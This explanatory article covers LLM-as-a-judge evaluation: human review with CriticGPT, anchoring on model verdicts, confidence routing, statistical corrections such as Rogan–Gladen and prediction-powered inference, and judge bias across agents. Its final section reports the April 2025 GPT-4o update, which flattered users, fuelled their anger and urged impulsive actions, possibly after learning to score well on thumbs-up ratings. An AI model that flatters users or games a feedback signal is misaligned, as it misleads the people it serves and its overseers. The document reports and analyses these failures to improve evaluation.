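The human reviewers came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per example. When they worked with CriticGPT, they started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several points, such as whether it missed serious problems and whether it invented any.

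On bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, the results were:

| | Coverage of serious problems | Invented problems and nitpicks | Preferred to an unaided person's critique |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Person alone | lowest | fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | higher | more | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | about the same as CriticGPT | between the two | 60.4% |

CriticGPT did even better on the inserted bugs, catching far more of them than people did. Contractors preferred model critiques of these bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. But CriticGPT had trained on similar bugs. People had an advantage on the natural bugs, because a human rater had already caught every one of them.

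OpenAI begins its public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), with the claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This figure is the preference rate in the table, where 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't mean that people with help found 60% more bugs or graded 60% of answers correctly.

Reviewers also added little to CriticGPT's coverage. They often deleted its comments but seldom added their own, so they worked mainly as a filter. Filtering is useful when false alarms are a serious problem, but it won't reveal problems the critic missed.

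McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Some of this difference may arise because people reviewed only the answers CriticGPT had flagged, and some may arise because the critiques influenced them. Nobody established how many of the lower ratings were right.

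The experiment that measured human accuracy directly found no significant benefit from critiques by an early version of the critic. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem and had 20 minutes to decide which one passed the tests, without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find mistakes this subtle but gave the critic only one attempt at each, and they suspect this made the task too hard for it.

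*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar limit when people rated whether answers were factually accurate, which the model did better than they did. AI assistance improved their ratings, but not beyond what the model achieved alone.

### When the reviewer adopts the model's verdict

The main objection to this arrangement is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is shown the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the model, which could cancel the benefit of having a human rater.

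*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In the main part, the workers read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines, and chose from 20 labels such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. The other groups saw GPT-4's suggested labels as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted on the form.

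| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the human labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per quote | 54 s | 66–79 s |

The F1 of 0.79 comes from the group that saw plain-text suggestions. Assuming its members would have chosen the original 40% anyway, they accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the suggestions that an unaided majority would have left out. They felt more confident but took longer, possibly because they had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

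Some of these changes may have been improvements, since a suggestion can remind someone of a label they overlooked among the 20. Schroeder and colleagues couldn't tell which version was better because they had no expert labels. They caution that crowd workers may be easier to influence than experts. The suggestions changed the findings as well as the scores. Unaided annotators found that 4 quotes mentioned basing vaccine decisions on data, while those who saw GPT-4's text suggestions found 19.

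Anchoring is probably weaker with CriticGPT, because reviewers can check a comment about a line of code, and they rejected many comments. Still, OpenAI acknowledges that its trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems the model had invented.

### Why agreement after exposure is too high

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns of the table, yet its F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79. The human labels had moved closer to the model's, so they were no longer an independent check on it.

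The judge from the first section makes the effect easy to calculate. It passed 90 of 100 answers and agreed with a human on 80. Suppose the human sees the judge's verdict first and adopts it in 60% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed:

| | Human grades blind | Human sees the verdict first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both pass | 75 | 84 |
| Only the judge passes | 15 | 6 |
| Only the human passes | 5 | 2 |
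| Both fail | 5 | 8 |
| Agreement | 80% | 92% |
| κ | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Judge's measured specificity | 25% | 57% |

If blind agreement is a and the reviewer switches to the judge's verdict on a share s of the disagreements, the measured agreement is a + (1 − a)s. A developer would take the second column as evidence that the judge is decent, although the judge still passes the same bad answers.

Blind labelling avoids this because people grade the calibration sample before they see the judge's verdict. The annotators in Im's study of customer-service agents and the raters in the 2023 MT-Bench study both worked this way. The MT-Bench raters saw GPT-4's explanation only after voting, and counting the changes they were then willing to make would have raised agreement, with ties included, from 66% to about 78%. People can still use the judge's explanation afterwards to settle disputes, as long as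 their first verdict stays on record.

Some current tools do the opposite. *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026), for example, shows reviewers a judge's proposed label and highlighted claims, then uses the reviewers' labels to decide which judges are good enough to keep. To reduce anchoring, reviewers must choose a label themselves instead of clicking "approve". I doubt this is enough, because two of the groups in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment also had to select every label themselves, and their agreement with GPT-4 still roughly doubled.

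In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a debate format that showed raters arguments for both sides made them less likely to over-rely on the AI. But they also ignored good advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve over the baseline.

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, proposes having the expert work before the model instead of after it. In her prototype, the expert first reads anonymous answers, highlights important information and writes notes. The model then turns each note into a precise question and checks which answers address it. The expert can see these matches straight away and reword a question that is too narrow or too broad. Dietz describes the tool but doesn't test whether it produces better labels.

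### Criteria that change during grading

People often work out what they are looking for as they grade. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. Blind labelling assumes that people already know what they are looking for. The researchers watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes several versions of a code check or judge prompt for each one, and keeps those that best match the user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Most participants were checking whether a model had correctly extracted names from 100 tweets.

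Some participants added a criterion when they saw an unexpected kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two people at first rejected any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. Another participant began to wonder whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike".

A rubric fixed in advance can therefore miss things that people come to care about, even if experts wrote it, as physicians did for HealthBench. Drift also makes agreement harder to interpret. If a rater becomes more lenient halfway through, a judge that consistently applies either the earlier or the later standard will disagree with some of the labels. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those grades did not reflect what the participant thought.

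A person who relaxes a criterion from "all" to "most" may have realized that the first rule was too strict, or may have got used to the model's mistakes. The study was small, and its results don't show which happened. A practical compromise is to grade a first batch to discover the criteria (one participant suggested at least 20 examples), write down the criteria with reasons for any change, and then grade a fresh sample blind. If new kinds of failure appear later, the rubric has to change again, and old and new scores are no longer directly comparable.

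### Dividing the items between people and the judge

People and the judge can also split the items instead of reviewing every one together. With routing, the judge grades the items that are easy for it and people grade the rest. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, dividing the items by the model's confidence finally produced better ratings than either people or the model alone. The paper stresses that this requires a well-calibrated model, one that is right more often when it is more confident.

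*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to set the confidence threshold. The LLM judge gives a verdict only if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the item to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the item stays ungraded, and a developer could send it to a person.

To choose the threshold, they start with a very strict one and lower it step by step. At each step, they count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with human labels in a calibration sample, then calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. They stop before this bound exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the judge disagrees with people on 15 of 200 accepted items. The observed rate is 7.5%, but the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 10.5%, so the threshold is too low.

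Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement with the human majority on pairs of summaries and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever it gave that verdict a probability of at least 90% met the target in only 42% of the runs. A threshold based on GPT-4's observed error rate, without the upper bound, met it in 47.5%. The full method, which includes the upper bound, met it in 90.8%, but it graded only 55.7% of the pairs, so people would have had to grade the other 44%.

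Part of the problem was overconfidence. On a set of chatbot answers, GPT-4's confidence differed from its agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues reduced the gap to about 10 points by prompting the judge five times, each time with sample verdicts from a different human annotator, and averaging the results. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) also found that LLM judges were right significantly less often than their confidence implied.

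Routing can work well with current judges. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a cheap commercial judge, JEV, which returns a probability for each possible verdict but no explanation. On the 3,744 items where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 94.4% for GPT-6 Astra. On the other 1,106 items, JEV was right 67.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 75.0%. Passing only the uncertain items to GPT-6 Astra was therefore about as accurate as using it for every item. Here too the second grader was a model, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done.

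### Confident mistakes

Routing fails when the judge is wrong and confident, because nobody looks at the item again. Li and colleagues measured what share of each judge's errors came with a confidence of 0.9 or more:

| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---:|---:|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

If people checked only the verdicts on which Gemini 3.1 Pro reported less than 0.9 confidence, they would miss about two-thirds of its errors on JudgeBench. People wouldn't necessarily catch a larger share of a stronger judge's errors this way. GPT-6 Astra made far fewer errors than JEV on JudgeBench, but it reported high confidence on a larger share of them.

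Confidence can also become uninformative when the task changes. Li and colleagues had three judges check 200 general answers for false claims without any source text. The judges matched the human labels only 53.5% to 56% of the time, yet their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96. JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Some of the labels may be wrong, as many of the disputed labels in another part of the same dataset were, but a confidence threshold that worked on other tasks would still be unsafe here. Misleading style had a smaller effect. When JEV was at least 90% confident, its error rate was 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% on pairs where the worse answer was more elaborate.

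The items that reach people may also be hard for people to judge. Jung and colleagues found that their LLM judges tended to abstain on items that people considered subjective, so a developer should budget for several raters per item.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 outputs and is confident about 800, of which it gets 40 wrong. Even if people grade the other 200 perfectly, those 40 errors remain. The labels from the 200 can't be used to reliably estimate the judge's error rate on the 800, because people graded only the outputs the judge was unsure about. To estimate that rate, people also have to grade a random sample of the 800 without seeing the judge's verdicts.

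## Correcting a judge's scores with a sample of human labels

A developer can estimate what share of a model's outputs are good even if some of the judge's verdicts are wrong. If people grade a random sample of the outputs blind, the developer can measure how far off the judge's score is on average and correct for it. This makes the overall score usable, but it doesn't change individual verdicts or make the judge less biased.

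Even a judge that agrees well with people needs this correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with 90% agreement can put a model's score 10 points too high or too low. If the judge errs in opposite directions on two models, it can rank them wrongly even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart.

A judge's errors can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge marks answers to 100 yes/no questions by comparing them with its own, 80 of which are right. A model that gets the same 80 right and 10 of the other 20 matches the judge on 90 questions, because both also give the same wrong answer to the remaining 10. A model that gets all 100 right matches the judge on only 80, so the better model gets the lower score.

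### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The older of the two main methods comes from medicine. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that makes mistakes, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to LLM judges. Let θ be the share of outputs that people would pass and p the share that the judge passes. The judge's passes include good outputs that it passed rightly and bad ones that it passed wrongly:

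p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, a judge passes 70% of a chatbot's answers. On a sample that people also graded, it passed 90% of the good answers and failed 60% of the bad ones. The corrected pass rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60, or 60%. If 60% of the answers are good, the judge passes 90% of those, which is 54% of the total, and 40% of the bad ones, which is 16%, for the original 70%.

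With these error rates, the judge overstates the pass rate of any model whose true rate is below 80% and understates it for any model above 80%. It also halves the differences between models. If a new version raised the true pass rate from 60% to 70%, the judge's figure would rise only from 70% to 75%.

Dividing by 0.50 undoes the halving, but it also doubles the random error in the judged pass rate. A weaker judge has a smaller divisor, which makes the result noisier. If sensitivity and specificity add up to exactly 1, the judge passes good and bad outputs equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from the judged rate. Chance variation in a small sample can also produce an impossible corrected rate. With the error rates above, a judged pass rate of 35% would give −10%.

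### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't use sensitivity and specificity. It starts with the judge's average on many outputs and adds the average difference between people and the judge on a random sample, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0:

θ = (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs) + (average of human minus judge on the labelled outputs)

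Suppose the same judge grades 2,200 answers and people grade a random 200 of them. The judge passes 70% of the 2,000 answers that people didn't grade. In the sample, people pass 126 answers (63%) and the judge passes 146 (73%). The average difference between the human and judge scores is 0.63 − 0.73 = −0.10, so the estimated human pass rate is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 0.63. This is probably slightly too high, because the judge passed 73% of the sample but only 70% of the other answers. By chance, the sample probably contained a larger share of good answers than the rest.

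How much to trust that hint depends on the judge. A weighted version of the method, often called PPI++, therefore multiplies it by a number λ:

θ = (human average on the sample) + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs − judge's average on the sample)

With λ = 1, this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best λ is the covariance between human and judge verdicts, divided by the product of the variance of the judge's verdicts and 1 + (labelled outputs / unlabelled outputs). In the example, 54% of answers are passed by both people and the judge, compared with the 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% expected by chance, so the covariance is 0.54 − 0.42 = 0.12. The judge's variance is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. The best λ is 0.12 / (0.21 × 1.1), or about 0.52, and the estimate from this sample is 0.63 − 0.52 × 0.03, or about 0.61.

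### What a judge adds to 200 labels

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For 200 human labels and a true pass rate of 0.60, it is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or 0.035. Adding the judge through plain PPI hardly improves this. The judge and people disagree on 22% of answers, so the difference between them has a variance of 0.22 − 0.10² = 0.21, almost as large as the 0.24 for the human labels themselves. The standard error is

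√(0.21 / 2,000 + 0.21 / 200) = 0.034

The table compares the methods for this judge and for one whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95. "Worth" is the number of human labels that would give the same standard error without a judge. The figures follow from variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method, with 200 human labels | Standard error (0.90 and 0.60) | Worth | Standard error (0.95 and 0.95) | Worth |
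|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 0.035 | 200 | 0.035 | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.058 | 70 | 0.021 | 540 |
| Plain PPI | 0.034 | 210 | 0.019 | 650 |
| Weighted PPI | 0.030 | 270 | 0.018 | 740 |

With the weaker judge, averaging the 200 human labels alone gives a better estimate than Rogan–Gladen. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples plain PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that for pass/fail verdicts the weighted version of PPI has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

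*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the accuracy a judge needs for the Rogan–Gladen correction to beat human labels alone. Even at a true pass rate of 50%, the most favourable case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both. None of seven judges reached the required accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini did reach it on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge is accurate enough depends on the task as well as the judge. Correcting GPT-4.1-mini's win rates for six Chatbot Arena models removed nearly all the bias, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

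Rogan–Gladen's one advantage over PPI is that it can still work with old human labels, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Suppose the developer releases a better chatbot with a true pass rate of 80%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.90 and 0.60. The judge now passes 80% of answers, and Rogan–Gladen correctly gives (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.80. PPI would subtract the old difference of 0.10 and give 0.70. The old difference is now too large because the new chatbot gives fewer bad answers for the judge to pass by mistake. PPI would need fresh human labels of the new chatbot's answers to correct this.

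### The factor-of-two limit

The value of a judge under weighted PPI depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. If people label n of N outputs, the labels are worth

n_eff = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

For the weaker judge, ρ² is 0.29, which gives the 270 in the table. Grading millions more answers with it would only raise this to 280, because the remaining uncertainty comes mainly from the judge's mistakes rather than from having too few verdicts.

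Dorner and colleagues asked how large ρ² can be when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. They proved that in that case no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge grades.

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, so the judge makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers, and its 100 mistakes are all rejections of right answers. Half of its rejections are then false, ρ² is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. If the model and the judge were both right 99% of the time, each label would be worth at most 1.98.

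With the stronger judge in the table, 200 human labels give as precise an estimate as 740 would without it, because the judge's verdicts are right 95% of the time and the chatbot's answers only 60%. If the chatbot's accuracy rose to 97%, 200 labels with the same judge would be equivalent to only about 290. So a judge tends to save fewer labels as the models it evaluates improve, unless it improves too.

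In experiments on MT-Bench and MMLU, a set of exam questions, Dorner and colleagues rarely found savings above a factor of two, and only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

The condition concerns the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, so the limit may not apply on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, for example because the judge's prompt contains a reference answer. The limit matters most when the judge has to work out for itself whether an answer is right, as on JudgeBench.

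### How many labels, and how good a judge

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the same relationship into a planning formula. The developer first decides how many human labels would be enough without a judge, n*, and then calculates how many are needed with one:

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − ρ²))

If the target n* is 200 and the judge grades 2,000 outputs, people need to label only 65 outputs when ρ² is 0.70, and 147 when it is 0.29, as for the weaker judge in the example. The number of human labels, n, can't fall below n* × (1 − ρ²), however many outputs the judge grades. That minimum is 60 for the first judge and 143 for the second.

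But the developer has to know ρ² before collecting the labels. Kim suggests running a pilot study and planning with a cautious value. If the true ρ² were 0.50 instead of 0.70, the 65 labels would be worth only about 126. A pilot with 30 labels can't rule that out, because an estimate of 0.70 from so few labels is compatible with true values from roughly 0.47 to 0.85.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to find out when a judge is accurate enough to be useful. He recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a κ of about 0.6 and makes each human label as informative as about 1.5 labels used without the judge. Below a ρ² of 0.2, or a κ of about 0.43, he advises dropping the judge and using only the human labels. The weaker judge in the example, with a κ of 0.52, falls between the two thresholds. The judges in the MT-Bench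 re-test, at 0.38 to 0.51, would fall near or below the lower one, but this comparison is rough because their verdicts included ties.

For the human labels, Arawjo recommends:

- at least 30 for each system under comparison, and never fewer than 15
- a random sample of the outputs, not the easiest or most interesting ones
- the same questions for every system, if all the systems answered the same questions
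- separate data for improving the judge's prompt, because a prompt adjusted to the sample will make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere

Thirty labels are a minimum for the statistics to work, but they are too few to detect a small improvement. With a pass rate of 60%, an estimate from 30 labels alone has a standard error of 0.09. A judge that errs on 5% of outputs also has about a one-in-five chance of matching people on all 30, and PPI would then apply no correction. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to the sample, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails.

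He also warns against skipping the correction when agreement is high. In one simulated case with a κ of 0.81, a test on uncorrected verdicts found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. On graded scales, these false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a judge that follows people closely has little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

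If labels are very scarce, a method that accepts a little bias may give a smaller total error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but keeps the error rates within a plausible range. For example, if the judge caught 9 of 10 labelled failures, the method would restrict its detection rate to between about 0.71 and 0.94. This lowered the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with the other methods tested, roughly the gain from 10% more labels. A version that also separated outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to 30%.

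### Error rates that don't carry over to another agent

Labelling a fresh sample for every model or agent is expensive, so developers may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. Jain and colleagues did this, using labelled feedback from some models to correct the scores of another. It works if the judge is equally accurate on the labelled models and the new one. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, accepted for a conference in February 2027) shows that reusing error rates can go badly wrong for agents.

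Their starting point is an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, the collection of expert-labelled web-agent runs. It sorted the runs by length and calculated the sensitivity of three judges:

| Judge | Shortest third of runs | Longest third of runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| AER | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 0.48 |

The judges recognized most of the successes in short runs but missed more than half of those in long ones. Correcting each agent's score with error rates from the other agents gave results that ranged from 10 points too high to 19 points too low. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis and caution that it doesn't show that length causes the errors. Longer runs may also involve harder tasks, and the longest group includes runs that were cut off at a limit.

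A judge that misses more successes in long runs can reverse a ranking of agents even when it isn't told which agent it is grading. Suppose it passes 90% of successful short runs but only 40% of successful long ones, and fails 90% of unsuccessful runs of any length. The developer measures its error rates on a sample in which a fifth of the successful runs are long. This gives a sensitivity of 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90.

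The developer then compares two new agents. Agent A succeeds on 60% of tasks but works slowly, so 80% of its successful runs are long. Agent B succeeds on 50% of tasks, and all of its successful runs are short.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True success rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Judge's sensitivity on this agent | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Share of runs the judge passes | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Success rate after correction | 0.34 | 0.57 |

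The corrected rates are (0.34 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.34 and (0.50 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 0.57. The judge had already ranked the agents in the wrong order, and the correction widened the false gap from 16 points to 23.

Ameur and colleagues derive a formula for this error. Let s₀ and t₀ be the sensitivity and specificity from the calibration sample, and s and t those for the new agent. With many runs, the corrected rate will be off by

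bias = (θ × (s − s₀) + (1 − θ) × (t₀ − t)) / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

The bias is 0.60 × (−0.30) / 0.70 = −0.26 for agent A and 0.50 × 0.10 / 0.70 = +0.07 for agent B. The order reverses whenever the difference between the two biases (0.33) is larger than the true gap between the agents (0.10). More calibration labels from the original agents wouldn't help, because 0.80 is already the right average for those agents.

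As with position bias, a majority vote over repeated judgments would strengthen this bias. With three independent judgments of each run, the judge's sensitivity on long runs would fall from 40% to 35%.

One remedy is to measure the error rates separately for each kind of run and correct each group with its own rates. That would work in the example, where only length matters. With more characteristics, many groups soon have too few labels. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted runs into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, the groups that had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures covered only 21% of the new agents' runs. With 4,800 labels, such groups covered 80%, but the average error in the success rate was still 0.077.

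When some groups have no human labels, the overall success rate can be reported as a range. If a fifth of an agent's runs belong to such a group, the success rate in that fifth could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the range for the overall rate is 20 points wide. In one of the simulated examples, the range was 0.445 to 0.645 and the true rate was 0.525. Applying the judge's error rates on short runs to the rest gave an estimate of 0.431, which is below the range.

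### Random human audits

The more dependable remedy is to have people grade a random sample of each new agent's own runs, which Ameur and colleagues call an audit. This works even if the developer doesn't know that length is the problem. In the example, people would pass 60% of the sample of agent A's runs and the judge would pass 34%, so PPI would add 0.26 to the judge's score, giving 0.60. For agent B, the judge's wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out, so the agent's score would stay at 0.50.

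Ameur and colleagues use a more general version. A statistical model first predicts each run's chance of success from the judge's verdict and the run's characteristics. For each audited run, the method subtracts the prediction from the human label and divides the result by the run's chance of being audited. A run with a one-in-ten chance therefore represents itself and nine unaudited runs. Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it, provided that the audited runs are chosen at random and the prediction for a run never uses that run's label.

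They tested the methods on four simulated agents, repeating the experiment 250 times:

| Method | Average error in success rate | 95% intervals that contained the true rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| One correction for all agents | 0.168 | 1.6% |
| Separate corrections by kind of run, with known error rates | 0.018 | 93.9% |
| Audit with equal chances for all runs | 0.023 | 93.9% |
| Audit that favours uncertain runs | 0.021 | 95.0% |

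The single correction never put all four agents in the right order, even though it used the exact average error rates from the calibration runs. Its largest bias for any agent was 0.245, compared with less than 0.003 for the audits. Separate corrections worked, as the second row shows, but only because the simulation supplied error rates that a developer would have to estimate.

The data in this experiment are semi-synthetic, and no live LLM judge graded real agents. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a judge's accuracy differs this much between agents, but not how often such differences occur. The AgentRewardBench figures suggest that large differences occur in practice, but those figures come from older judges. Ameur and colleagues say the next step is a test with real agents and current judges.

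Auditing also takes a lot of human labelling. If people labelled 100 of 1,000 runs for each agent in the two-agent example, plain PPI would estimate the 10-point difference with a margin of error of about 13 points. It would put the right agent first about 94% of the time, but the developer usually couldn't be confident of the order. The judge is also more useful for agent B, where ρ² is 0.64, than for agent A, where it is 0.17, below the level at which Arawjo would use the judge at all.

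A simple random sample is a sensible default, because more elaborate ways of choosing what to label help little. In Ameur and colleagues' largest simulations, giving all runs the same chance of being labelled produced a variance only about 8% above the lowest possible. Kim found that labelling a larger share of the items where the judge is weak reduced the number of labels needed by up to 13% when the judge was much better on one kind of item than on another, and by about 2% when the difference was moderate.

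Replacing the human audit with more judges is riskier. Three judges are enough to estimate the success rate without human labels, but only if their errors are independent given the true outcome and the kind of run, and judges often make mistakes on the same runs. When Ameur and colleagues made simulated judges' errors more alike, this method's average error rose from 0.009 to 0.034. With a human audit of 10% of the runs, the average error stayed below 0.01.

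An ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one look at the data, so a developer who keeps checking the audit results and stops as soon as one agent seems to be ahead is more likely to be misled. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated such intervals after each of 3,000 runs, the intervals contained the true rate throughout in only 53.5% of simulations. Intervals designed for continuous checking did so in 99.5%, but they were wider. The developer can also avoid the problem by fixing the number of labels in advance.

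Finally, similar tasks provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good coding agents on 400 tasks, ten from each of 40 software projects. Treating the tasks as independent produced at least one false difference between agents in 18.8% of simulations. Treating each project as one unit reduced this to 3.5%.

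## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: from evaluation results to a release decision

Even accurate scores don't settle whether to release a new version of a model, since many updates improve some things and worsen others. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, that had done well in most of its tests. Within days, OpenAI withdrew the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release the update.

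### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI often tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one release candidate. The April candidate included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. The combined model then went through four kinds of checks, ending with an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

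| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for math, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | Free conversation with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Presumably passed, since the A/B test comes afterwards |
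| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |

Some testers worried about the model's tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable results, and it launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. OpenAI gives no figures for any of the checks, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvements were or how many testers had doubts.

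The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

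### A missing test and an outweighed warning

OpenAI made two separate mistakes, one of which was not measuring sycophancy in any of the evaluations it used for release decisions. Its published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The offline evaluations could therefore be accurate in everything they measured and still not detect the sycophancy.

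OpenAI's other mistake was to give favourable scores more weight than the testers' unease. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and argues that having so many makes it easy to assume they cover everything that matters. He has some sympathy for the decision, because relying on a feeling that something is wrong seems risky when the scores look strong.

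Adding a sycophancy test corrects only the first mistake. The next unexpected fault will have no test either, and good scores elsewhere could still outweigh a bad sycophancy score. Giving testers more influence helps with the second mistake, but their complaint was too vague to show what needed fixing. OpenAI could have delayed the launch and tried to measure the testers' concern by having people compare answers from the old and new versions, without knowing which was which, in conversations where the user was mistaken or angry.

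It is also easier to see in hindsight that the testers were right. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge how much weight such doubts deserve.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence alone, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before launch, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. The commitment to block launches addresses the second mistake, but it leaves open who decides and how strong the evidence must be.

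### Thumbs-up data in training and in testing

The update also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the ratings and that GPT-4o learned too easily to score well with it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

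The A/B test also measured thumbs ratings, so it was a weak check on whether training had taught the model to please users in the moment. Users would have rated such a model well whether or not its advice was good. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's conversations with ChatGPT change over time.

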